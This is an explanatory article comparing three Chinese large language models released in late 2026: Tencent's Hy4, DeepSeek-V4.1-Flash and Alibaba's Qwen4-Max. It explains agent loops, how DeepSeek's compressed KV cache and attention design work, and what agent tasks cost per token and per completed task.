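# Hy4, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen4-Max Preview as rival approaches to AI agents

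## The three releases and how commentators contrasted them

Hy4, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen4-Max are large language models from three Chinese companies. Tencent, which makes Hy4, also runs the messaging app WeChat and a very large games business. DeepSeek is a research company that publishes its models for anyone to download. Alibaba, the online-shopping and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen family, and Qwen4-Max is its flagship. All three appeared between late August and mid-November 2026.

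A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and writes a continuation, one small piece at a time. For some years, most people used these models as chatbots, which answer a question and stop. The 2026 models are meant for longer jobs. *阿里发布Qwen4-Max预览版* ("Alibaba releases Qwen4-Max preview", 2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, relays Alibaba's statement that its new model focuses more on completing real tasks than on answering questions. Tencent and DeepSeek pitched their models similarly.

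Press coverage nonetheless presented Hy4 as the model for operating a computer and doing office work, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the cheap and fast one, and Qwen4-Max as an all-purpose flagship for coding and professional software. These labels may reflect three strategies for building the same kind of system, or only differences in marketing. Telling which requires some vocabulary, which is easiest to learn by following one job from start to finish.

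### One task through the loop

Suppose an office worker asks a model to find out which of the company's suppliers raised their prices this quarter and to chart the increases. The answer is in a folder of invoices that the model has never seen.

All three models take in text and images but write only text, so they cannot open a folder themselves. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else. It gives the model tools, stores its history and runs its actions. A tool is any operation the harness can perform on request, such as listing a folder, opening a file, running code or searching the web. At the start, the harness combines the worker's request, a description of each tool and some standing instructions into one long document and sends it to the model.

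The model reads the document and writes what comes next. This could be a reply to the worker, but here it is a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it. This call lists the invoice folder. The harness recognises the format, runs the operation, and adds the result, such as forty file names, to the end of the document. It then sends the whole document back to the model, which writes the next call to open the first invoice.

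Around the twelfth invoice, the text extraction tool returns an empty page because the file is a scan. If the model ignores the empty result, the chart leaves out one supplier, and the worker may never find out. A more careful model treats the blank as a sign that the tool failed and asks for the page as an image. It might later add up the invoices, find that the total disagrees with the ledger, and reopen the one that looks wrong. When the model writes a reply with no tool call, the loop ends and the worker gets a chart.

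An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, calling tools and reading their results. The loop is simple. Good agents differ from bad ones mostly in how well they choose each step and how early they catch their own mistakes, because every later step builds on the earlier ones.

Some of the supplier data may be in an old accounting program that the harness has no tool for. The harness can then send the model a screenshot, and the model can return a position to click or a string of keystrokes. Operating software through its screen, mouse and keyboard, or by typing commands in a command line, is called computer use.

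The loop is also why so much of the talk about these models concerns the cost of reading. Models read and write in tokens, units of text about the length of a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. The model rereads the whole document on each pass through the loop, so the reading adds up. If the opening document is 10,000 tokens, each pass adds 2,000 (500 that the model writes and 1,500 of tool results), and the job takes 50 passes, then the last pass reads 108,000 tokens. In total, the model reads 2.95 million tokens and writes 25,000, or 118 read for every one written.

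The growing document has to fit inside the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Most of the document stays the same from one pass to the next, so providers store the results of processing earlier tokens in a KV cache instead of computing them again. They bill this cached input at a lower rate, but DeepSeek (2026) wrote in its launch announcement for V4.1-Flash that these charges often make up a large share of an agent's cost. DeepSeek made a much smaller cache one of the model's main selling points.

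Companies quote a model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Hy4 and V4.1-Flash both use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. V4.1-Flash picks 6 out of 384 "experts" for each token and adds one shared expert that works on every token, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model on vLLM's serving software. It chooses somewhat differently for image tokens, so that pictures and text do not compete for the same experts. The parameters a model uses for one token are its active parameters. Their number roughly determines how much arithmetic a token takes, while the total number of parameters roughly determines how much memory the servers need.

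### Dates and specifications

Tencent was the first of the three to release its model, publishing Hy4 preview and its weights on 28 August. Tencent's announcement (2026) lists 770 billion total parameters, 49 billion of them active, and a context window of more than a million tokens. *Tencent Unveils Hy4 Preview* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes the release as part of a wider push at the company, which had released its Hunyuan 3.0 model in April and had hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead its AI platform work.

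DeepSeek followed on 10 September with V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek calls it the smallest model in a new family, but also used it to replace its flagship, V4-Pro. The company announced that from 14 September it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, and charge V4.1-Flash rates for them, until it releases a V4.1-Pro. On 17 October it updated the model to V4.1-Flash-1017.

Tencent released the finished Hy4 on 4 November. In the launch announcement, Tencent (2026) promised the weights and a system card (a document on the model's behaviour and safety testing) "in the coming days". On 11 November, Alibaba opened Qwen4-Max Preview to subscribers of its Token Plan and to early users of several of its apps. The full model followed on 16 November.

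Hy4 and Qwen4-Max launched twelve days apart, but V4.1-Flash was nearly eight weeks old when Hy4 launched. An account that puts all three launches within about two weeks of November therefore has DeepSeek's date wrong. Tencent used DeepSeek's October version in its own launch-day comparison.

| Release | Date (2026) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Inputs | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
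| Hy4 preview | 28 August | 770 billion | 49 billion | text | over 1 million tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 September | 552 billion (DeepSeek's count) | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output | text, images | 1 million tokens |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October | update of V4.1-Flash | – | text, images | – |
| Hy4 | 4 November | 770 billion | 49 billion in the preview | text, images | over 1 million tokens in the preview |
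| Qwen4-Max Preview | 11 November | – | – | text, images, video | up to 1 million tokens |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | – | – | – | – |

A dash means that the launch material and coverage cited here do not give the figure. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 with vision and computer-use capabilities* (2026) repeats the total of 770 billion parameters for the finished Hy4, but the active count and context window come from the August announcement. The Qwen row is based on TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026), which gives no parameter count.

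The models barely differ in two of the columns. All three companies offer a context window of a million tokens, about nine times what the invoice job needed at its longest. All three finished models also accept images, although Tencent was the last to add this. Hy4 preview could not, so in August it could not have processed the scanned invoice unless another program read the scan first. Only the Qwen entry lists video.

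The active parameters differ much more. Hy4 preview uses about three times as many as V4.1-Flash for each token it writes and about six times as many for each token it reads. The reading figure is lower for V4.1-Flash because of what DeepSeek calls a causal encoder–decoder, which uses less of the network for input than for output. That is a sensible place to save computation in a loop that reads 118 tokens for every one it writes. A low active count means less arithmetic per token, but whether that hurts quality has to be judged from finished tasks.

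The total size of V4.1-Flash is less certain than the table suggests. Agent Community's *DeepSeek's Cheap Agents Go Local* (2026), a short news digest on a site for agent developers, describes the model as a 552-billion-parameter backbone plus 196 billion "engram" parameters that serve as a kind of memory. DeepSeek's announcement mentions only the 552 billion. If the digest is right, the full model has about 748 billion parameters, which nearly closes the apparent size gap with Hy4.

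### The contrast as commentators drew it

Most of these commentators wrote about one company at a time, so the contrast comes from comparing their articles. This comparison calls for some caution because a September article on DeepSeek could not have covered the finished Hy4, and praise for a feature in one model does not show that the others lack it.

Computer use was the Hy4 feature that drew attention. Dotson (2026), in *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model*, for the technology site SiliconANGLE, put it in the headline along with visual understanding. TechNode reported that Hy4 can work through both command lines and graphical interfaces, and that its training targeted particular programs such as the 3D-modelling tool Blender. A week later, ifeng also listed 3D modelling and operating software among the uses of Qwen4-Max Preview. DeepSeek's announcement mentions only that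 its model can take in images, which is necessary for reading a screen but doesn't show that the model can use one well. The launch material alone therefore suggests a difference between DeepSeek and the two larger companies, but even that could just reflect what each chose to advertise.

Commentators on DeepSeek, by contrast, wrote mostly about price. Agent Community relayed a claim that V4.1-Flash reaches 98% of the score of Astra, OpenAI's closed model, at 1.4% of the cost. It also reported speeds of 300 to 500 tokens a second, but noted that the benchmark claims remained unverified. TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* also ended by asking whether the results would hold up in independent testing. Investors seem to have reacted before that question was settled. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reported that shares in the rival Chinese developers MiniMax and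 Z.ai fell more than 8% that Thursday, and Alibaba's fell more than 2%.

Even if the 98% figure is accurate, benchmark scores average over many tasks, so a model can come within two points of another while failing far more often on the longest jobs, which are the ones people want agents for. The cost figure has a similar weakness, because users are paying for a finished chart, and a cheap model that needs three attempts to produce one loses some of its price advantage. DeepSeek's rivals also soon offered low prices. Tencent offered Hy4 at half price on its cloud service until the end of December, and Alibaba's opening discounts cut Qwen4-Max Preview to as little as a tenth of its list price for new users. These promotions are temporary and reveal little about what it costs to run the models.

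Reliability is the claim with the weakest support. Tencent reported that Hy4 invents facts less often than Hy4 preview did and makes fewer errors from unsupported assumptions. Both results come from internal evaluations that compare Hy4 with its own earlier version, so neither shows that Hy4 is more reliable than V4.1-Flash or Qwen4-Max. The ChinaTechNews report on the August preview also warned of delays on complex queries and excessive self-verification. An agent that rechecks every invoice three times will miss fewer scans, but it will also take longer and read many more tokens. A commentator who calls Hy4 reliable and V4.1-Flash fast may therefore be partly describing how much checking each model does by default. Tests that record errors, time and cost on the same tasks would be needed to find out.

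The three companies differed in how openly they released their models. DeepSeek put V4.1-Flash on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on the day of release. Tencent had opened the weights of Hy4 preview and promised those of Hy4. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max. It is less clear what a business can do with open weights of this size, given that DeepSeek mentioned 2,000 graphics processors and a storage cluster in its invitation to large operators.

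### Rivals with a shared shop window

Other commentators thought the models were the wrong thing to compare. Kim Hyun-min's *텐센트·알리바바·바이트댄스, AI 오피스 전면전* (2026), published in South Korea's *Electronic Times* in July, before any of these releases, argued that Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance were fighting over which program people open first when they start work. It reported that the website of Tencent's office agent WorkBuddy drew 20.97 million visits from PCs in June, up from about 8 million just after its launch in March. *腾讯推出跨应用AI办公平台* (2026), an October article in Singapore's *Lianhe Zaobao* about Tencent's new cross-app office platform, described the company as using its huge range of apps to push agents into everyday work. CNA's *China's AI race is heating up. Can Tencent hold its ground?* (2026) also suggested that WeChat and games might give Tencent an edge.

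If these writers are right, a model's design matters less than the software people already have open. In their favour, DeepSeek's launch announcement names WorkBuddy, including its coding counterpart CodeBuddy, as an official partner with full support for V4.1-Flash. A WorkBuddy user could therefore give the invoice job to DeepSeek's model without leaving Tencent's product. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, also reported in October that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing. The two firms are still rivals, since their models compete for the same users, but Tencent stands to gain if either one wins.

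According to TechNode, Tencent's product teams helped train Hy4 and evaluate it against real workflows. If that worked, Hy4 should do better inside WorkBuddy than a model trained elsewhere, and WorkBuddy would be part of the model's design as well as a place to sell it. Running Hy4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the same jobs, first in WorkBuddy and then in a harness that belongs to neither Tencent nor DeepSeek, would show how much of any lead comes from pairing Hy4 with WorkBuddy.

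None of the three was the strongest model available. In August, Fong's *Chinas AI boom triggers global tech realignment* reported scores of 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 53 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The first two are closed models, available only through services run by their makers or partners. V4.1-Flash scored higher than V4-Pro in DeepSeek's own tests, so the August gap overstates how far behind DeepSeek was by the autumn. But OpenAI had also made progress, and even the boldest claim for V4.1-Flash that Agent Community relayed placed it slightly below Astra.

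## How DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rereads long contexts cheaply

In the invoice job, the model read 2.95 million tokens, although the instructions, the tool results and its own output came to only about 108,500, and the rest came from rereading. A language model's parameters do not change after training and it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so its only record of the job is the document that the harness sends. If the harness leaves out the seventh invoice, the model cannot use the information on it.

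DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash to make this rereading efficient, and explains the design in a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: Pushing the Limits of KV Cache Compression* (2026). The October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, appears to share the design. In *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Explained*, Aleinikov (2026) reviewed DeepSeek's documentation of the update and found reported gains in agent tasks, coding and vision, but no new architecture.

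### What the cache holds

A model first processes the input, in a phase called prefill, and then writes the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Both phases rely on attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. In each layer of the network, every token gets a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the content filed under that label. The token being processed also gets a query. The layer compares this query with the keys of earlier tokens and blends the values whose keys match best.

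A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the document grows. The server can therefore store them in the KV cache and process only the newest tool result on each pass through the agent loop.

The cache then becomes a bottleneck too. While the model writes, the cache must stay in the graphics processor's fast memory (HBM), which is scarce and expensive. The more of it each conversation's cache takes up, the fewer conversations a processor can handle at once. The processor also spends time fetching cached keys and values for every token the model writes. Between calls, the server moves the cache to solid-state drives (SSDs) or ordinary memory, and later has to copy it back.

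DeepSeek's first model needed about 389,000 bytes of cache per token, 437 times as much as V4.1-Flash. At that rate, the final document of the invoice job would take up 42 GB for a single user, more than half the memory of an 80 GB processor. V4.1-Flash needs about 96 MB for the same document.

### Half the network for reading

V4.1-Flash has 40 layers. In an ordinary network of that depth, an input token has to pass through almost all of them, because each layer computes keys and values from its own intermediate result. DeepSeek's Causal Encoder–Decoder ends the trip halfway. The bottom 20 layers form the encoder and the top 20 the decoder. For text beyond the last few tokens, the decoder takes its keys and values from the output of layer 20:

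Cₗ = H₂₀ · Wₗ, for layers l above 20

Here H₂₀ is the output of layer 20, Wₗ is a matrix of trained weights, and Cₗ is the data that layer l will use later. An input token can stop after layer 20, so reading it uses only 8 billion active parameters. An output token uses 16 billion because it must pass through every layer for the model to choose the next token.

"Causal" means that each token in the encoder draws only on earlier tokens. Encoders in older translation systems also drew on later ones. With that design, each new tool result would change the encoder's output for everything before it and make the cache useless.

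Stopping halfway means that distant text is processed less deeply. The top layer uses a version of that text that has gone through 20 layers, compared with nearly 40 in an ordinary network. To compensate, DeepSeek also gives every layer sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 128 tokens and uses keys and values computed at that layer.

The decoder's windows are still empty when the model is about to write its first token. Each window depends on the one below it, so filling them exactly would mean running the last 2,560 input tokens (20 layers times 128) through the decoder. A typical tool result in the invoice job was only 1,500 tokens. DeepSeek instead runs only the last 128 tokens and accepts approximate values, a shortcut it calls bounded replay. It simulated this shortcut during the later stages of training so that the model could adapt to it.

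The halving helps only with tokens that the server has not processed before. The invoice job has 83,500 such tokens in instructions and tool results, plus the 25,000 that the model wrote. Leaving attention aside, the design cuts the arithmetic for the whole job by a little over a third. It does not shrink the cache. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) analyzes the general form of this architecture and shows that its cache is exactly as large as that of an ordinary network with the same number of layers. The memory savings come from how V4.1-Flash handles attention.

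### Sharing keys and values between layers

The previous generation, DeepSeek-V4, already compressed its cache by pooling neighbouring tokens into shared entries. Raschka describes it as combining two methods, one that compressed the text moderately and read a selection of the entries, and another that compressed the text much more and read all of its entries. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, the milder method pooled four tokens into one entry, and the V4 cache was roughly 2% of the size a common older design would need.

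V4.1-Flash replaces both methods with Compressed Sparse Attention 2 (CSA2). A complete CSA2 layer first turns the output of the layer below into cache entries, one for every two tokens in the encoder and one for every token in the decoder. A small component called an indexer then scores those entries against the current query, using its own short keys, and picks the 512 with the highest scores. Finally, the layer attends to those 512 entries and its sliding window, and passes the result to the next layer.

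Most layers skip part of this work. DeepSeek assigns each one a fixed mode:

| Mode | Keys and values | Choice of 512 entries | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | computes and stores its own | makes its own | 4 |
| Reindex | borrows from an earlier layer | makes its own | 4 |
| Reuse | borrows from an earlier layer | borrows from an earlier layer | 30 |

The table omits the two lowest encoder layers because they use only sliding windows. The other 18 encoder layers form three groups of six, each with one Full layer followed by five that reuse its results. The 20 decoder layers form five groups of four. A Full layer at the bottom supplies keys and values to the entire decoder, and each of the four later groups begins with a Reindex layer that selects from them again.

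So only four of the 40 layers store anything about distant text. If all 38 CSA2 layers kept their own entries, the cache would be almost twelve times as large. V4.1-Flash pools neighbouring tokens less than V4 did (two to one or not at all, instead of four to one), but compensates by sharing entries across layers.

Sharing keys and values reduces variety between layers. In an ordinary network, one layer might use its keys to track which supplier a number belongs to while another tracks dates. Here, up to 20 layers must use the same set of keys and values, although each still has its own query. Selection can also leave out relevant text. When the context holds a million tokens, 512 decoder entries are about 0.05% of it. If the indexer misses the line in a contract that explains a price rise, the three to five layers that reuse its selection will miss it too.

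### Searching a million tokens

Reading 512 entries takes little compute, but finding them takes a lot, because an indexer has to score every entry in the context. V4.1-Flash has five indexers in its decoder, so with a million tokens in the context, they would have to score five million entries for each token the model writes.

In the hierarchical indexer, the lowest of the decoder's five indexers narrows the search for the other four. It scores every position, groups the positions into blocks of eight, and gives each block its highest score. The 2,048 best blocks form a pool of 16,384 positions, from which the four later indexers choose their 512 entries. At a million tokens, this reduces the decoder's scoring from five million entries to about 1.07 million. The encoder's three indexers still scan everything, which adds 1.5 million.

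Here too, an early mistake is hard to undo, because a passage that scores badly at the bottom of the decoder never enters the pool, even if a higher layer would have identified it as important. DeepSeek applied the same restriction in the later stages of training, so the layers have at least been trained to work within it.

DeepSeek calculates that the computation for each output token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. The calculation counts an operation on 4-bit numbers as a quarter of an operation on 16-bit numbers, which makes the indexers' computation look smaller because they work with 4-bit numbers.

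### Four-bit numbers

Each cache entry is a list of 512 numbers. V4 stored most of them in 8 bits each, and V4.1-Flash uses 4. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so every group of 16 numbers also has an 8-bit scale that records how large the group's values are. An entry takes 256 bytes for the numbers and 32 for the scales, or 288 in total.

A coarse format can fail by rounding away small differences or by running out of range. DeepSeek shows that range isn't a problem. The format reaches 2,688, while the network's design keeps values below about 22.6, and the largest value DeepSeek saw in training was around 10. Rounding does lose information, so DeepSeek trained the model with rounded values during post-training, the stage after it has learned from general text, and describes the remaining loss as marginal. The sliding windows stayed at 8 bits because they proved more sensitive.

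The processor converts each entry back to a more precise format before using it. The 4-bit cache therefore saves memory and copying but not arithmetic, and it works on processors that cannot calculate directly in this 4-bit format.

### Guessing ahead with DSpark

The techniques so far make reading more efficient. DSpark speeds up writing, which is slow because each pass through the network produces only one token and requires the processor to fetch billions of parameters from memory.

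DSpark is a small three-layer network that predicts the next five tokens from the last 128. The full model checks all five predictions in one pass, keeps those before the first wrong one, and replaces that one. This saves time because checking five tokens in parallel takes little longer than generating one. If each prediction had an 80% chance of being right, a pass would produce about 3.7 tokens on average.

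DSpark also estimates how likely each guess is to be accepted, and the server uses those estimates to decide how many to check. An idle server can check unlikely guesses with spare capacity, but on a busy server those checks take capacity away from other users.

This general method, speculative decoding, need not reduce text quality, because the full model determines every final token. It wastes the computation used for rejected guesses. DeepSeek's description of DSpark gives neither an acceptance rate nor a speed-up, so it is unclear how much DSpark contributes to the model's overall speed.

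### Keeping the cache between calls

An agent spends much of its time waiting for tools or people. DeepSeek stores the cache for distant text mostly on SSDs and guarantees to keep it for at least 72 hours. A worker who leaves the invoice job on Monday evening can therefore continue on Tuesday morning without paying full price for the history.

In V4, sliding windows took up nearly half of this long-term storage, even though a window is useful only for the next few minutes of an active session. V4.1-Flash instead keeps windows for minutes in a pool that takes up 10% of each machine's ordinary memory. If a window has expired, the model rebuilds an approximation of it by replaying the last 128 tokens of the stored text. Removing windows from long-term storage nearly halves the space needed, and shrinking the distant-text cache to a quarter of its old size brings the total down to about an eighth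 of what V4-Flash needed.

As a side effect, the model's internal state depends slightly on where the server resumed from its cache, so the same document can give slightly different results after a pause than if the model had read it in one go. DeepSeek found that this barely affected the quality of responses.

### What the compression costs in quality

DeepSeek's evidence about losses is mostly words like "barely", "marginal" and "negligible". Researchers usually measure such losses with an ablation, in which they train or run the same model with and without one component and compare the scores. DeepSeek evidently ran ablations, but the technical report does not include a table of them. It also does not include a retrieval test at a million tokens, such as hiding a fact at different depths in a long document and asking the model for it.

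The closest substitute is a set of scores for the base models, meaning the models before post-training:

| Test | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-V2 (questions about long documents) | 44.7 | 45.2 | 51.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 68.3 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 69.5 | 79.4 | 76.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts from memory) | 30.1 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
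| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 85.7 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

V4.1-Flash is almost twice as large as V4-Flash and was trained on newer data. It gained 6 to 12 points on the tests of knowledge and programming, but only half a point on long documents, where V4-Pro is still 6.3 points ahead. These scores would be consistent with the compressed cache having weakened the model's ability to use long texts and better data having made up for it, but they don't establish this, because the models differ in too many ways and V4.1-Flash also fell behind on MGSM, which doesn't test long contexts.

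The LongBench-V2 score also does not reflect two of the riskier techniques, the hierarchical indexer's restricted pool and the 4-bit cache for keys and values. DeepSeek introduced both during post-training, so the base model did not have them.

Tests of the finished model are more encouraging, although they do not isolate the cache's effect either. Vals AI, an independent testing company, found that the model scored 4.3 points higher than the last version of V4-Flash on its combined index and 11.1 points higher on legal research. Other improvements evidently outweighed any damage from the compression. Yicai Global's *Early Testers Hail 'Incredibly Fast' DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Beta Tests* reported testers' impression that the model found information in long contexts more than five times faster than an earlier experimental model.

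DeepSeek attributes nearly all the gains from post-training to better training tasks and environments, which suggests that the architecture contributed little to making the agents better. It also warns that wrong selections in CSA2 and approximate windows "may still cause capability degradation in untested boundary cases". A long agent job could well contain such cases, since it combines a very long history with many pauses and often depends on one detail from hours earlier.

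### A million tokens in 0.89 GB

DeepSeek says the cache for distant text takes 890 bytes per token, which matches the size calculated from the model's settings. Each cache entry uses 288 bytes for keys and values and 68 bytes for the indexer's key, which consists of 128 4-bit numbers and their scales, for a total of 356 bytes. Three encoder layers each store one entry for every two tokens, and one decoder layer stores one for every token. Together they store 2.5 entries per token, or 890 bytes.

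A million tokens therefore need 0.89 GB of cache. V4-Flash needed about four times as much, roughly 3.6 GB. If a group of processors has 100 GB left over for caches, it can hold about 112 conversations of that length, up from 28 with V4-Flash.

The figure leaves out the sliding windows, which take up about 2.6 MB per conversation if their entries are as wide as the others. That is tiny next to 0.89 GB, but in chats shorter than about 2,900 tokens, the windows take up more room than the rest of the cache. The figure also leaves out working memory for the computation and the drafts that DSpark makes.

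The model itself is by far the largest omission. Even at 4 bits each, 552 billion parameters would fill 276 GB. DeepSeek also confirms the 196 billion Engram parameters that Agent Community counted. These form lookup tables that the model uses to retrieve stored information about the last two, three or four tokens. The tables take about 196 GB, but the server can keep them in ordinary memory because the text alone determines which rows are needed, so it can fetch them early.

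A small cache therefore helps most when many people share one copy of the model. Someone who runs V4.1-Flash for a single user still has to hold all the parameters and saves less than 3 GB on a million-token conversation.

### What a hundred calls cost

Off-peak, a million tokens cost $0.003 as cached input, $0.15 as uncached input and $0.60 as output; peak rates are double (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Puter's *DeepSeek API Pricing* (2026) confirms that the October update left these prices unchanged.

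Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, and each one rereads 200,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Rereading 20 million tokens in total costs $0.06 if they all come from the cache and $3.00 if none do. The 100,000 output tokens add another $0.06.

| What the cache supplies | Reading, off-peak | With output, off-peak | With output, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $0.06 | $0.12 | $0.24 |
| Everything after the first call | $0.09 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
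| Nine calls out of ten | $0.35 | $0.41 | $0.83 |
| Nothing | $3.00 | $3.06 | $6.12 |

The top row assumes that the server processed the 200,000 tokens before the job began. The second row includes the cost of that first reading. After that, the cost depends mostly on how many tokens miss the cache. An uncached token costs 50 times as much as a cached one, so missing 2% of the tokens roughly doubles the cost of reading.

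Cache misses are easy to cause by accident. The server can reuse its cache only up to the first token that differs from the stored text, because all later keys and values depend on that token. If a harness puts the current time at the top of its instructions, nearly everything is billed at the full rate on every request. If it summarises old steps to keep the document short, everything after the change is also billed at the full rate, which can cost more than leaving the document alone.

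Peak hours are easier to plan for. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines them as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday, which is the working day in China except for the lunch break. An office in New York that runs its agents from nine to five never pays the peak rate.

The new prices look less generous over a longer period. DeepSeek had raised its prices sharply in August. Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reported that V4-Flash output went from $0.28 per million tokens to $1.32 at peak. The reseller APIYI recorded the other rates from before and after the change. The last column below prices the invoice job at each set of rates, assuming that the cache supplies everything the model has already read or written:

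| Rates per million tokens, off-peak where it applies | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Invoice job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, before 16 August | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | 2.7 cents |
| V4-Flash, from 16 August | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | 5.5 cents |
| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 3.6 cents |

Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, cited by TNW, put the September price cut at up to 32%, which matches the cut for uncached input. The price of cached input fell by 57% and that of output by only 9%. Both input prices were then slightly above their July levels, while output still cost more than twice as much as in July.

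DeepSeek attributes the price cut to its more efficient architecture, which is plausible because the largest reduction was for cached input. But in July the company had charged even less for cached input, with a cache four times the size, so prices don't reliably show how much the new design saves. The design may have let DeepSeek profit from a rate it had previously subsidised, or the August increase may have been a response to a processor shortage.

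At the August rates, rereading from the cache was the largest item in the invoice job, at 37% of the cost. At the September rates it is the smallest, at 24%, and the largest is the 25,000 tokens that the model writes, at 42%. For jobs like this one, a further cut in the cache price would save little, and less than writing fewer tokens would.

The price gap with other companies' models is much wider. Franzen priced 100 requests that each reread 500,000 cached tokens. They cost $0.15 on V4.1-Flash off-peak, $15 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, $20 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 on Claude Opus 5. The other three companies charge a tenth of their normal input rate for cached tokens, while DeepSeek charges a fiftieth. Even uncached input on V4.1-Flash, at $0.15 per million tokens off-peak, costs less than cached input on any of the other three models.

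These are DeepSeek's own rates, and other companies can run the model and set their own prices. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) tracked V4.1-Flash-1017 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to different hosts. The listed input price fell from $0.15 to $0.03 per million tokens on 24 November and returned to $0.15 two days later. A low input price is worth less to an agent if the host doesn't discount cached tokens. At $0.03 per million with no cache discount, the 20 million tokens in the example would cost $0.60, ten times what DeepSeek charges when its cache holds them all.

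## Speed and cost per completed task

DeepSeek charges little per token, but the number of tokens the model uses also affects how much the finished chart in the invoice job costs and how long it takes. In the autumn of 2026, Alibaba and Tencent both worked on reducing that number.

### Where the time and money go

An agent's working time adds up over the steps of the loop:

T = N × (w/s + r + u)

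Here N is the number of steps, w is the number of tokens the model writes in each step, and s is its output speed in tokens per second. The other two terms are waiting times, with r for the time the server takes to read the newest text and u for the time a tool takes to run.

The invoice job has 50 steps, and the model writes 500 tokens in each. If it writes 100 tokens a second, and each step also needs one second for reading and three for tools, a step takes nine seconds and the job takes seven and a half minutes. Doubling the output speed would save only about two minutes, because reading and tools would still take four seconds per step. If the faster model also wrote 1,500 tokens per step and needed 70 steps, the job would take more than 13 minutes.

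Such differences in length are common because these models write out their reasoning before they act. Providers bill this text as output, whether or not the user sees it.

Extra steps also add rereading. If the opening document has D tokens and each step adds a tokens, the total reading is

R = N × D + a × N(N − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With the invoice job's figures (D = 10,000 and a = 2,000), a model reads 3.7 times as much if it takes 100 steps instead of 50.

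*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes independent evaluations of Alibaba's previous flagship from its launch in August. They found that Qwen3.8-Max had low prices per token but wrote more tokens than its rivals, which drove up its cost per task.

### Qwen4-Max's new architecture

Alibaba published no benchmarks with the preview of 11 November, so the figures here are for the finished Qwen4-Max of 16 November. PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean account of Alibaba's announcement, gives the model's size as 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as Qwen3.8-Max. Active parameters fell from 95 billion to 71 billion, and Alibaba redesigned three parts of the network.

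The first is attention. The layers come in groups of four, and the first three in each group are Gated DeltaNet layers. These have no growing cache of keys and values. Each keeps a table of numbers of fixed size and updates it with every token. In the general form of the method, the update is

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜkₜᵀ

S is the table, k and v are the new token's key and value, and I is the identity matrix; multiplying by it leaves the table unchanged. The bracket erases what the table held under the new key, and the last term writes the new value in its place. The number α fades older content, and β sets how strongly the new value overwrites the old one. Processing the millionth token takes no more work than processing the tenth, but a table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a million tokens.

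The fourth layer makes up for this by attending directly to the earlier text. It was an ordinary attention layer in Qwen3.8-Max, but Qwen4-Max uses Qwen Sparse Attention, in which an indexer selects whole blocks of text.

Alibaba also changed the residual connections. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers can read. Qwen4-Max keeps four such totals, and each layer has one gate that controls what it reads from them and another that controls what it writes back. Alibaba wanted to improve information flow between layers and make training steadier. It reports that training ran to the end without a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's error that can force engineers to go back to an earlier version.

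The last change concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. At the second layer, Qwen4-Max looks up short sequences of tokens in a large table and adds what it finds there. A common phrase such as "purchase order number" can have its own entry, so the network needs less computation to work out the phrase's combined meaning. The table adds 328 billion parameters to the model's 2.4 trillion but very little arithmetic. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) compares it to a cache of frequently repeated calculations.

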